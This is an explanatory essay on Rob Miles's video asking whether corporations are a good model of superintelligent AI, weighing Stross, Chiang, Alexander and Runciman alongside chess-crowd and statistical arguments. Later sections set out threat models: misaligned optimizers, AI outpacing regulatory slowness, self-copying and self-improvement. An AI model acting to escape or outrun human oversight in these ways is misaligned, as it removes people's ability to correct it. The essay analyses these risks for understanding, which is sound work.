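# Rob Miles on whether corporations are a good model of superintelligent AI

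## What is the comparison between corporations and AI, and who has made it?

The corporate analogy is the claim that corporations are, or closely resemble, superintelligent AI systems, in that they are artificial things that pursue their own goals and are more capable than any one person. The science fiction writers Ted Chiang and Charles Stross put forward versions of it within ten days of each other in December 2017. A year later, Robert Miles made a video about whether the analogy is a good one.

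The producer of the podcast Clearer Thinking introduced Miles in 2021 as a science communicator who focuses on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing accidents and other harm. His video "Why Not Just: Think of AGI Like a Corporation?" came out on YouTube in December 2018 and is about fourteen and a half minutes long. It is part of his series "Why Not Just", in which he examines whether simple-sounding suggestions for making AI safe would help.

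### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is software that can reason and act across the whole range of tasks that people can. An agent is anything that makes decisions and takes actions to reach goals. A superintelligence is an agent that far outperforms the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, so a chess engine doesn't qualify, even though it beats every human at chess.

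In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people do. A collective superintelligence gets its power from combining many minds. A quality superintelligence thinks better than any human, no matter how much time or help the human has. A company is the obvious candidate for the collective form. It is harder to say whether it also has any of the speed or quality, and Miles spends most of the video on that question.

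An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from those of the people it affects, whether or not it is malicious. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips because that is its only goal. It can get better at making paperclips, but its goal cannot change, so it carries on even when the result is terrible for the people who built it.

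### Three conclusions from one comparison

Miles presents the analogy as an objection he sometimes hears. The objector knows the usual case for worrying about AGI, which is that people will one day build agents that can reason about the world in general, and that those agents may be very good at achieving their goals, which may not match ours. The objector says this has already happened with corporations. They think about the world in general, outperform individual humans at a range of cognitive tasks, and aim at profit or shareholder value, which is not humanity's overall goal. The objector concludes that a corporation is a kind of misaligned superintelligence.

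People who accept this much then draw different conclusions, mostly, Miles says, along political lines:

- Corporations threaten human values just as a misaligned AI would, so society should control them much more tightly, or get rid of them.
- Corporations have helped to bring about an enormous rise in wealth and well-being over the last couple of centuries, with fairly minor side effects. If that is what misaligned superintelligences do, there is no reason to worry about AI.
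- Corporations cause problems, but existing institutions control them well enough that they do useful things "without literally killing everyone". So the way people handle corporations may teach us how to control AI.

Miles addresses only the third camp, which is sensible in a series about safety proposals, since only that camp has one. The first two mainly disagree about whether corporations have been good for the world, and a person could settle that without knowing anything about software. The third camp needs the resemblance to be close, because a method that restrains a company will carry over to an AI only if the two are alike in the respects that make the method work. The second camp needs this too, because if corporations are only slightly superintelligent, their fairly mild record is weak evidence about something far more superintelligent.

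At the start of the video, Miles assumes for the sake of argument that corporations don't use AI systems. They do, but accounting for that would make the comparison recursive. This simplification excludes companies that increasingly use software to do their thinking.

Miles's third camp would take controls that already work on companies and apply them to AI. *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment*, a later post on a forum for discussing AI risk, recommends instead that researchers test methods for aligning AI on companies, which are at least available for experiment. It describes corporations as very weak superintelligences with a familiar supervision problem: a firm's stated objectives can differ from the ones it actually pursues, and it has to supervise through middle managers and employees who only partly share its aims. Such tests could be worth doing even if companies only loosely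 resemble AI, though a success would then be weaker evidence that the method works on AI.

### Corporations as slow AI

Of the people who made the comparison before Miles, Stross took it most literally. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a keynote at the Chaos Communication Congress in Leipzig on 27 December 2017, he told an audience of hackers that artificial intelligence had arrived between 1553 and 1844, in the form of "the very old, very slow AI's we call corporations". In 1844, Britain passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which let people register a company for a fee and gave the company a legal personality separate from theirs. Founders had previously needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. Stross also read out a definition by Stewart Kyd, who wrote the first English treatise on corporate law in the late eighteenth century. Kyd defined a corporation as a collection of individuals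 united into one body, which outlives its members and can act in several respects as an individual. Stross asked the audience whether that sounded like a piece of software.

Stross bases his case on more than the legal form of corporations. He argues that they have goals and act on them. They also have a life cycle, which is getting shorter. He put the life span of a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, at 60 years in the 1950s and under 20 by 2017, largely because companies take one another over. The people inside are replaceable, much as cells in a body are. Even a chief executive can be removed if he damages the firm, as the film producer Harvey Weinstein was a couple of months earlier. Replaceability is probably the best part of the argument, because it answers the natural complaint that a corporation is just some people. If a company can change all of its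 staff and keep heading in the same direction, no particular employee explains that direction.

Stross separates a company's overt goal, such as making electric cars or beer, from the implicit goal all companies share of generating revenue. He teased Elon Musk, who was then warning about paperclip maximizers, for running what Stross called a battery maximizer (Tesla), an orbital payload maximizer (SpaceX) and a solar panel maximizer (SolarCity). Stross said that companies mostly bring in revenue by pursuing the overt goal, but sometimes they instead manipulate their surroundings, for instance by lobbying, so that the money comes in regardless.

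The passage on Musk gives the hidden goal as return on shareholders' investment, but less than a minute later the goal is revenue. These differ, because a firm can raise its revenue by selling at a loss, which hurts its shareholders. His argument for the revenue goal is also about survival. A company that makes no money goes bust or gets bought, so making money is as vital to it as breathing is to a mammal. But mammals don't maximize breathing, and a company could likewise earn enough to survive while pursuing other goals. Competition may push firms to earn as much as possible, but that needs a separate argument.

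Stross himself concedes that the automobile industry in isolation is not a pure paperclip maximizer. He says one has to add the oil companies, road builders, accident insurers and others to see the outline of a "paperclip-maximizing ecosystem", which kills about 1.25 million people a year. That ecosystem is a web of corporations and governments with no management and no single decision-maker, so it looks much less like one AI with one goal than a single corporation does.

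Stross's position doesn't quite fit any of Miles's three conclusions. He is closest to the first camp in his view of companies, which he thinks will "cook the planet" if that pays. But he wanted to forecast technology, and he used the history of companies as a guide to how AI would behave. He expected tools that optimize themselves in ways people can't follow, not superintelligence. Earlier in the talk he dismissed the singularity, the idea that self-improving AI will abruptly transform the world, and said he saw little evidence of human-like AI coming soon.

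The idea was not new to him in 2017. His novel *Accelerando* already had hostile AIs descended from trading systems.

### Does the likeness count against fear of AI?

Chiang had used the comparison nine days before Stross, for a different purpose. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017), an essay for BuzzFeed, began with an example from Musk. An AI given the job of picking strawberries redesigns itself to do the job better, and eventually destroys civilization to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that most people find this absurd, and suggested that so many technologists may take it seriously because they already know entities that behave this way. The strawberry picker grows exponentially and destroys its competitors until it has a monopoly, which he said every tech startup would like to do.

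The essay centers on insight, a psychological term for recognizing one's own condition, or more broadly for seeing patterns in one's own behavior. Chiang found it odd that an AI could solve problems beyond any human and yet never step back to consider whether its course was a good idea. Then he realized that corporations lack insight too. The people who run them are presumably capable of it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it, and it trains them to replace their own judgment of what is good with "whatever the market decides". The public therefore expects government to oversee companies, but Chiang thought it had barely tried to do so on the internet. He found it ironic that people were discussing how to make AI friendly when nobody had made sure that the goals of Facebook or Amazon matched the public good.

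Chiang concluded that technologists assume a superintelligence would stop at nothing, as they did, because they can't conceive of moderation as a virtue. In his words, Silicon Valley has "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". His own worry was the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon. He thought companies should rethink how they practice capitalism, without giving it up.

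Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* on Slate Star Codex. He accepted the likeness. Evolution optimizes for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and a future superintelligence would be another optimizer that isn't human, so it would naturally have things in common with a corporation. But he objected to using the likeness to show that AI fears are absurd. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but no astronomer has treated that as evidence on whether black holes exist. Alexander thought Chiang's inference was worse than this, because corporations and AI resemble each other in how they work. A fusion power plant would work like a star in some ways, but it would be very strange to conclude that stars are the real fusion plants and that nobody will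 ever build one.

Alexander was just as critical of Chiang's amateur psychology. Chiang's diagnosis is projection, in which people attribute their own traits to something else, though he never uses the word. Alexander wrote that he hesitates to make this diagnosis even with his own patients unless he knows them very well, because it is such an easy way to dismiss a real concern. Any idea can also be explained this way, which he showed with a mock theory that nuclear physicists came up with chain reactions because they were living through one. Chiang's diagnosis also didn't fit the facts, since the worry about superintelligence came from Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Silicon Valley's tycoons took it up later, after the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking had endorsed it.

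Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. A commenter called komponisto wrote that Chiang was really arguing that capitalism is dangerous, for the same kinds of reasons that tech billionaires think AI is dangerous. On that reading, Alexander had refuted a case against AI risk that Chiang never set out to make. Another reader thought the essay was neutral, perhaps complacent, about AI.

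This is about half right. Chiang is certainly writing about capitalism, and his complaints about Google and Facebook don't depend on his claims about superintelligence. But he also wrote that the doomsayers' fears are probably genuine and that this "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat", and he uses the idea of a devil in their own image to explain the fears away. Alexander's objection stands on that point. Komponisto's comment even strengthens it, because a likeness to capitalism could show that AI is harmless only if capitalism were harmless, and Chiang believes it isn't.

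Alexander skipped the question of whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, as one of his first commenters complained. He replied that he would address an argument about AI itself if Chiang made one. The commenter pointed to Chiang's claim that superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who proves theorems all day. Another reader replied that this defeats itself, because if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, it would be rash to assume that most of them are safe.

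Chiang's own account of companies answers his point about insight. He says that a superintelligent AI "ought to realize" that a planet of strawberry fields is in nobody's interest. But he also says that the people who run corporations are capable of this kind of reflection, and that it changes little because nothing rewards them for acting on it. Alexander makes the same observation about Facebook, where people know that users value offline friendships but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. So an agent can understand what people want and still do something else. If the corporate analogy is any good, this is one of the more useful things it shows, and a reason to take the strawberry picker more seriously.

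Chiang's view of corporations therefore puts him in Miles's first camp. Like the second camp, he isn't worried about AI, but he doesn't share its reason, because he doesn't think companies have turned out well. Miles's list doesn't include this combination of views. It also doesn't include the view of Alexander, who accepts the comparison and uses it to illustrate what a non-human optimizer is like.

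People disagree about whether Stross also made the projection charge. Cory Doctorow, who wrote up the Leipzig talk for Boing Boing (2017), said that he, Chiang and Stross held the same view, including that captains of industry project fears of their own businesses onto computers. One of Alexander's readers said that Stross had accused nobody of projection and had not used the analogy to make AI fears look absurd. The reader seems to be right about the passage on Musk, where Stross says only that Musk isn't paying enough attention to his own companies. But Stross also makes another argument from resemblance, that belief in the singularity has the shape of Christianity, with an original sin and a Satan, and that if something looks like a religion "it's probably a religion". Alexander's point about black holes is a fair reply to that argument too.

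### Artificial agents

One reader in the same comment thread complained instead that singling out corporations takes a good deal of motivated reasoning. Any economic system can reward people for the wrong things, the reader wrote, and systems that rely more on the force of the state are almost certainly worse in this respect. David Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, includes states in the comparison. His talk at a machine learning conference, *States, corporations, thinking machines* (2017), treated states, companies and AI together as forms of artificial agency, and he expanded the idea into a book, *The Handover* (2023). The computer designer Daniel Hillis has also compared both corporations and nation states to AI.

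Runciman argues that people have been building superhuman artificial versions of themselves for centuries. Modern states date from the seventeenth century and modern corporations from the eighteenth and nineteenth. He thinks both have more in common with smart machines than with ancient Rome or other pre-modern forerunners, mainly because a working model of a state or company can be replicated in very different places and run by very different people. Denmark and South Korea, for example, are both rich modern states but have little else in common. As these forms spread, economic growth took off after millennia of near stagnation and life expectancy more than doubled. Runciman calls this transformation the First Singularity, and he counts world wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage among its harms. He adds that the power of states and corporations made it possible to build AI.

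Runciman's argument overlaps with those of all three of Miles's camps. He agrees with the second camp that states and corporations have brought benefits, and with the first that they are dangerous. He even says that if the world ends, they will have ended it. Like the third camp, he looks for lessons, which he finds in the long struggle to protect individuals from state power and corporate identity. But he doesn't infer that AI will turn out well because these earlier machines mostly did. He also rejects the simplification Miles makes at the start of his video. For Runciman, the pressing question is how AI systems, companies and states will interact, and whether they might cooperate in ways that leave people out.

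Runciman's more basic difference from the analogy as Miles states it is that he separates power from intelligence, a distinction he develops from Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651) Hobbes described the state as an "artificial man", an automaton made out of people. Runciman concludes that this doesn't make it an AI, because Hobbes compared the state to a watch, which moves without thinking. Many people acting together are stronger than one, but Hobbes, who had lived through the English Civil War, thought that groups tended to be stupider than their members. He wanted a state that would work even with a fool in charge. Runciman says such a state has "superagency", meaning that it makes things happen on a superhuman scale while being no smarter than anyone else.

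That passage is about states, and Runciman acknowledges elsewhere that groups sometimes know things that their members don't. But he defines corporations in the same way, by their ability to act in the world. If he is right, a company can be powerful, useful and hard to stop without being superintelligent.

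## Can a corporation think better than its best people?

If Runciman is right that a company can be powerful without being clever, we can't judge how clever companies are from their power alone. Miles assesses their intelligence in stages, asking whether a corporation is an agent, whether its intelligence is general, and whether that intelligence is superhuman.

Miles says corporations are "pretty much" agents. Economists often model both companies and people as agents that maximize their money, which Miles thinks is a useful simplification. The model fits companies better than people, though a company's stated goals may differ from the ones it pursues.

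He accepts even faster that corporations have general intelligence, because they are made of people and so have all the general intelligence that people have. This is fair as long as it refers only to the range of tasks a company can do, because if a person can do a task, a company can assign someone to do it. It doesn't mean that the company will use its people's intelligence well, which Hobbes doubted that groups do.

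Miles says corporations are "kind of" superintelligent. SpaceX can design a better rocket than any single engineer could, and designing rockets is a cognitive task, so SpaceX is superintelligent at rocket design. But by that standard a calculator is superintelligent at arithmetic. To be superintelligent in the sense that matters, companies would have to beat people across a wide range of tasks, and Miles thinks they don't beat people at strategy games.

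### One player against many

A company that had to win at StarCraft, a fast-moving computer war game, would hire the best players and play about as well as they do. Miles doubts it could do much better. Several reasonably good players controlling one army together will still lose to one very good player.

Miles used StarCraft as an example of a game at which humans still beat AI, but the example was already becoming outdated. DeepMind (2019) announced in January that its program AlphaStar had beaten Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's strongest professionals, 5–0 on 19 December 2018, the same month the video came out. AlphaStar won all ten of its recorded matches against professionals and then lost a live one to Komincz, according to PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best*. The early version had some unfair advantages, such as seeing the whole field of play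 at once. DeepMind removed them in a later Grandmaster version, which *Take That Humans* describes as on an equal footing with people.

None of this weakens Miles's argument, which requires only a game that teams play no better than their best member. But StarCraft is especially hard for a team because nobody has time to confer. A team has a much better chance at chess with a day or two per move.

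Miles's chess example is the game that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet in 1999 against anyone who wanted to vote. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* uses it for the same purpose. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters. They had 24 hours to choose each move, with advice from four young experts. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Miles mentions the win and calls the game "kind of weird", but says little else about it.

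In *Kasparov versus the World*, Nielsen draws almost the opposite lesson from it, concluding that the team was stronger than any of its members, and arguably stronger than any player in history except Kasparov at his peak. Kasparov admitted that he often couldn't tell who was winning, and that the balance swung decisively his way only after move 51. Nielsen gives much of the credit to Irina Krush, one of the four advisers, who was 15 and the US women's champion. Kasparov would normally have beaten her easily. Krush read the voters' forum, corresponded with stronger players, and kept a public tree of possible moves and replies with the best arguments for each. From move 10 to move 50, the voters always chose the move she recommended.

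A chess player called Steven disagreed in the comments. He pointed out that slow chess removes much of Kasparov's advantage, since everyone can look up openings and try out moves on a real board. He thought the crowd hardly mattered, and that Kasparov was really playing Krush and a few grandmasters. He also thought Kasparov would be the underdog in a game at one move a day against three clearly weaker grandmasters who analyzed together.

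Steven is probably right about who did the thinking. One voter wrote that by move 18 he had stopped reading the other advisers. But this doesn't answer the objection to Miles, because three players who can together beat someone stronger than any of them are thinking better than their best member. Krush's account in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) shows how this can happen. She found the team's most admired move, the tenth, while looking at positions on an old pocket set. For move 16 she was focusing on other ideas until the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman emailed to correct one of her evaluations, which led her to a better move. Khalifman won the world championship of FIDE, the international chess federation, during the game, so the team had at least one member of that class.

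Kasparov had advisers and read the World's public discussions, and both sides used chess programs, so the game is a messy comparison of one mind with many.

Chess.com has since run four more games of this kind. Former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat nearly 70,000 people in 2024. Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, could only draw with 143,000 in 2025 (also reported by Michigan Public, 2025). That game nearly ended early because 35% of the crowd voted on move five for a blunder that would have lost a piece. The blunder fell 700 votes short of being played. But Carlsen said that after the opening "they didn't give me a single chance" (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*).

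Later that year Levy Rozman, who holds the title below grandmaster, checkmated a crowd of 225,000. One of the crowd's coaches joked that the voters had caught "capturing fever" and couldn't be talked out of it in the team discussion (TarjeiJS, *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game*). In 2026 Judit Polgar, the strongest female player in history, checkmated a crowd of 77,000 in only 27 moves (TarjeiJS, *Judit Polgar Crushes The World, Checkmates 77,000 Players In 27 Moves*).

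That makes four losses and a draw for the crowd, and the biggest crowd lost to the weakest opponent. Adding voters clearly doesn't help much. But companies don't usually let every employee vote on strategy. They work more like Krush's arrangement, in which one person gathers the best analysis and recommends a move, and which produced play well above her own level. So Miles goes too far in saying that a company can't do much better than its best player. His claim that teams don't reach "highly superhuman performance" on such tasks is better supported.

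### Specialization

Companies do better when they can split a task into parts. In Miles's rocket example, one person is skilled at engines, another at aerodynamics, a third at structures and a fourth at avionics (the onboard electronics). He draws each person's ability as a curve with one narrow peak. If each person does what they are best at, the team's ability follows the tops of all the curves, so it is far broader than any one person's. But in each field it is no higher than the best specialist's. Miles expects the ability of superintelligent software to be both broader and higher.

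The distinction is clear for individual skills but less clear for whole products. Building a rocket takes all four skills, so a lone engineer who is excellent at engines but poor at everything else will build a bad one. A team that is only broad across the skills can therefore do far better than any one person at the whole task, which is why Miles could call SpaceX superintelligent at rocket design. The limit matters most for tasks that can't be split up, and Miles gives the example of coming up with a creative idea or a strategy.

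### Picking the best of many ideas

A team can still ask everyone for an idea and keep the best one. To see how much this helps, Miles built a toy model and simulated it a hundred million times. The quality of one person's idea follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so most ideas are near 100, with an occasional 130 or 70. In the model, everyone is equally able, their ideas are independent, and the team always knows which idea is best.

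This model has an exact solution. The expected quality of the best of *n* ideas is

100 + 20 · *m*(*n*),

where *m*(*n*) is the expected largest value among *n* independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For example, *m*(2) is 0.56, *m*(100) is 2.51 and *m*(1000) is 3.24. The last two columns of the table weaken Miles's assumptions in ways explained below.

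| Team size | Expected best idea | Miles's figure | If ideas have correlation 0.5 | If judgment is also imperfect (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 107 | 108 | 104 |
| 10 | 131 | – | 122 | 111 |
| 100 | 150 | about 125 | 135 | 118 |
| 1,000 | 165 | about 135 | 146 | 123 |
| 7 billion | 228 | – | 190 | 145 |

Miles's figures are too low for the model he describes. They fit a standard deviation of roughly 10 to 12, so his simulation probably didn't use the 20 he stated. With a standard deviation of 20, a team of a thousand gains 65 points over one person, rather than the 35 he gives.

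His main conclusion still holds, because the diminishing returns come from *m*(*n*), which doesn't depend on the spread. *m*(*n*) grows roughly like the square root of the logarithm of *n*. Going from one person to ten adds 31 points, going from ten to a hundred adds 19, and going from a hundred to a thousand adds 15. Miles left the case of seven billion people to his viewers. In that case *m* is about 6.4, so humanity's best idea would score about 228. Increasing the staff seven-million-fold, from a thousand people to seven billion, therefore adds about 63 points.

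Miles also says that even the worst ideas of the thousand-person team are ones an individual would hardly ever have. This is true whatever the standard deviation. Even on a one-in-a-hundred bad day, a single person would match the team's best idea only about once in 220 attempts. His statement that a hundred people are "only like 25% better" means less, because the percentage depends on the arbitrary choice of 100 as the score for an average idea.

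The model also supports Miles's earlier claim, which he made without evidence, that companies usually outsmart their competitors because a few of their decision-makers are unusually smart. One person whose ideas average 130 is about as good as ten ordinary people, so a company that wants better strategy should try to hire smarter people before it tries to hire more people. By the same arithmetic, an AI whose typical ideas scored 230 would do slightly better on its own than everyone on Earth together.

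### Why real companies do worse, and sometimes better

Miles says that his model is "way too optimistic" for corporations, for two reasons. One is that people's ideas about a problem are correlated. They went to similar schools and read the same reports, so they tend to miss the same things. If any two people's ideas have correlation ρ, picking the best one only takes advantage of the part in which they differ, so the gain is multiplied by √(1−ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the thousand-person team's best idea drops from 165 to 146. Its standard deviation also rises from 7 to 15, because when the shared part of everyone's thinking is bad, all thousand ideas are worse.

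The other reason is that someone has to recognize the best idea. If judgments of quality have correlation *r* with true quality, where 1 is perfect judgment and 0 is guessing, the gain is multiplied by *r*. When *r* is 0.5, seven billion independent people do about as well as a thousand would with a perfect judge. When both correlations are 0.5, the thousand-person team scores 123, the same as five independent people with a perfect judge. Nobody has measured these correlations for corporate strategy, so the values are only illustrations, but they show how quickly the advantage of size can shrink.

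The model is also too pessimistic because it picks the best of *n* separate proposals and leaves out how people improve each other's ideas. Khalifman found a flaw in Krush's analysis rather than submitting a rival move, and her next idea was better. When people build on each other's work like this, the result can be better than anything one of them would have produced alone.

Miles also claims that a team will never think of an idea "that no human could think of", which he says is kind of obvious. The model guarantees this, because the team can only pick from its members' ideas. But this doesn't limit how good the idea can be, since a normal curve has no upper end and a large enough team will eventually produce an idea of any quality. To establish a limit, Miles needs the separate premise that some ideas are beyond every human, however many people try and however much they help each other.

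AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, an introductory article on an AI safety site, supports something close to that premise by suggesting that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity. Einstein succeeded, it says, because he was thinking on a "qualitatively higher level". The article concludes, much like Miles, that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense. They excel at work that splits into many human-sized pieces, such as designing every part of a smartphone. It adds that Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than today's human groups, so companies only come close to even that kind of superintelligence.

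The example is plausible, but it relies on intuition because nobody can run the experiment. It also favors its conclusion a little by making the physicists average, when a company could try to hire Einstein. And Einstein was human, so his success shows that large numbers are a poor substitute for talent, but not that any idea is beyond all people. One reader of the article objected that clever enough organization might make many human minds work like one greater mind, and so reach a depth that numbers alone can't. Krush's analysis tree is a small step in that direction, since it helped a crowd play at close to Kasparov's level, though that is still a human level.

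### Recognizing a good idea

Miles thinks that even if a company somehow got hold of ideas no human could have, it would still be limited by how well its people can recognize good ones. Judging an idea is often easier than coming up with it, and machine learning relies on this. It is hard to write a program that tells cats from dogs, but easy to test one by showing it a lot of pictures. Judging can still be difficult, though. Anyone who watches a rocket explode can tell that the design needs work, but finding the fault in the blueprints takes nearly the same skills as designing the rocket.

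Miles's example of an idea too good for people to recognize is move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A commentator thought it was a mistake, but Miles says it "turned out to be pretty much the move that won the game". He argues that a company playing Go would never have made the move, because even if an employee had suggested it, the people in charge would have turned it down. A company's strategic intelligence is therefore limited by its decision-makers' ability to recognize a good idea.

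One way around this is to judge people by their record and then trust them. A manager who can't follow a brilliant Go player's reasoning can still see that the player keeps winning. The voters in 1999 did something similar when they followed Krush for forty moves. But a trusted person can still be wrong. On move 54 the voters followed her again, and later computer analysis showed that this move turned a drawn position into a lost one. Another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended a move that would have held the draw, but the voters didn't recognize that it was better.

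Companies can also test an idea without understanding it. If the rocket flies, the board doesn't need to know why. In such cases the limit is the cost of testing, and the board's intelligence matters little.

In a more striking case from mathematics, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis, which many other results in computer science had relied on, was that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes an exponentially growing amount of time. As Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the work came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets an ordinary program check every step. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days. So people could accept a surprising result they hadn't found, and then improve on it. They still had to check that the formal statement meant what they thought it did, but that is much easier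 than finding the proof.

A Go company could have played move 37 if it had such a checker, one that could verify a move without relying on anyone's feel for the game. Corporate strategy rarely allows this kind of check, so Miles's limit still holds for decisions like mergers. A company can't run a merger a hundred times to see how often it works. It tries once, waits years for the result, and even then may not know whether the plan was good or just lucky.

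## Can a corporation think faster than a person, or grow the way software can?

A company that must wait years to learn whether a merger worked lacks speed as well as judgment. Miles says computers tend to go from being unable to do a task to doing it much faster than people, and he expects the same of AGI. Whether a company can work faster than any person depends on how well its work can be divided among employees.

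### Sharing the work

Suppose a company has to add up a thousand numbers. Ten people can add a hundred each, and then someone adds the ten totals. Miles says more people will get through the list faster, however long it is. A simulation of a thousand seconds can't be divided this way, because whoever works out second 100 needs to know how second 99 ended. Miles calls this an inherently serial task, which extra workers can't speed up. He compares it to pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women take part. Most real work falls somewhere between these two kinds of task.

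Even adding the list of numbers has a serial part. One person working alone needs 999 additions. Ten people can do 99 each at the same time, and then one of them does nine more, so they finish in the time it takes to do 108. With a hundred people, each does only nine additions, but combining their totals takes another 99, which makes 108 again, so the extra ninety people save no time. A faster way is to add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, which takes five hundred people only ten rounds.

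Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967, gives the general limit. If workers can share a fraction *p* of a job, and the rest has to happen in order, then *n* workers finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

If 90% of a job can be shared, ten people work about 5.3 times as fast as one, and a thousand people about 9.9 times as fast. No group, however large, can work 10 times as fast, because the 10% that can't be shared still takes just as long.

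The formula can overstate a company's speed because it leaves out the time people spend coordinating. Fred Brooks, author of the software engineering classic *The Mythical Man-Month*, warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a thousand people form 499,500. But the formula also treats the amount of work as fixed. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) cites Gustafson's law as the counterpoint, since extra workers can take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. Companies get much of their advantage over individuals this way.

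### Getting a lot done, but reacting slowly

Miles therefore separates throughput (how much work a system completes in a given time) from latency (how long one thing takes from start to finish). Someone sending a large file can use a dial-up connection or mail a disk. Dial-up has low latency because each bit arrives quickly, but its throughput is also low. The disk has high latency because it takes days to arrive, but it can hold so much data that its throughput may be far higher.

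A company can get through far more work than any one person, but Miles argues that a system can't react faster than its slowest component. Since companies consist of people, they can't react faster than people, and in practice they are usually much slower.

This applies only to the parts a decision has to pass through. A company can work around a slow manager, or let a cashier give refunds without asking anyone. But if a person has to notice the problem and decide what to do, the company can react no faster than a quick person. Arbital makes the same point with the phrase "speed does not parallelize".

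Miles thinks corporations are relatively controllable in large part because they react so slowly that even governments can sometimes keep up.

Governments often regulate too late, a problem Stross had complained about a year earlier and called regulatory lag. His main example was the European rule that makes websites warn visitors about cookies, the small files that sites use to track them. He said the rule would have been a good idea in 1993 or 1996, but it didn't arrive until 2011, when companies were already tracking people by methods that don't need cookies. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, had said in 1995 that the web went through five years' worth of change every year. By that measure, Stross said, the rule was nearly a century late. He also cited the European Court of Justice, which had just ruled that Uber was a taxi service rather than a web app. Uber was eight years old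 by then and had spread around the world, subsidizing its drivers to push competitors out of business, and Stross pointed out that taxi drivers could go hungry waiting that long for a ruling.

These examples suggest that slowness protects the public less than Miles implies, though he did say only "sometimes". But Uber needed those eight years to spread, and it still existed to be bound by the ruling. Governments can act late and still have an effect because companies are slow too. Arbital notes that a corporation has to deal with rivals, governments and trading partners that all consist of people "running at equal speed". If an AI thought a thousand times as fast as a person, an eight-year court case would give it the equivalent of eight thousand years to plan. Stross disagrees with Miles about how well slowness has worked so far, but would probably agree that AI would remove that protection.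 He conceded in the same talk that the mechanisms for restraining companies do "even worse against true AIs", which change too fast for the law.

### Growing by copying

Arbital, an online reference work with many pages on AI alignment, lists speed among the advantages a paperclip maximizer would have over a company. Several of the others concern how the two could grow, which Miles's video doesn't discuss.

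A company that wants a second engineer as good as its best one has to find, hire and train that person. Software can copy itself whenever it gets more computing power, and according to Arbital the copies should cooperate perfectly. Software could also grow into a single larger mind. People in a company have to share ideas in words, which convey only a limited amount at a time, so some problems may need "one BIG brain" that hiring can't supply. If so, a larger mind could succeed where the ten thousand average physicists fail to come up with general relativity.

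Software might also improve its own algorithms, whereas a company can reorganize its departments but can't redesign its employees' brains. Arbital adds that companies show little interest even in the improvements they could make. Very few have set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on how the company's plans will turn out, perhaps because the results tend to embarrass overconfident managers. These advantages could also multiply a small lead. If one AI project is two months ahead of the next, and its AI starts to think a hundred times as fast as people, the AI can do more than sixteen years of human thinking in those two months.

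The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied these ideas to business in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central "mega-Sundar" would absorb everything the copies learned, and Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for it. Firms could also copy whole teams that had worked well together. Drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen, Patel argues that excellent companies haven't already taken over every market because their skill and culture are in their people, so they can't reproduce themselves the way an AI firm could.

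Patel says he is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. He also expects markets to remain a check, since even a very efficient planner has to learn from profits and losses whether its plans are good, and that feedback comes slowly.

Self-improvement is the most speculative item on Arbital's list, but some people inside the industry expect it soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated a chance of at least 60% that AI research with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028. He means an AI that could plausibly build its own successor (Clark, 2026, *Automating AI Research*).

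### Companies that use AI

Miles's assumption that corporations don't use AI left out little that mattered to his argument in 2018. By 2026, according to Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, businesses were using teams of AI systems as well as single ones for research, programming, data analysis and customer service. In most such uses, AI does tasks for a company that people still run, but a few small businesses have gone further.

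Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius did badly at first but improved after they gave it newer models and tools. They also gave it a boss, an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash. Direct discounts then fell by about 80%, though The Decoder described the results of having an AI boss as mixed.

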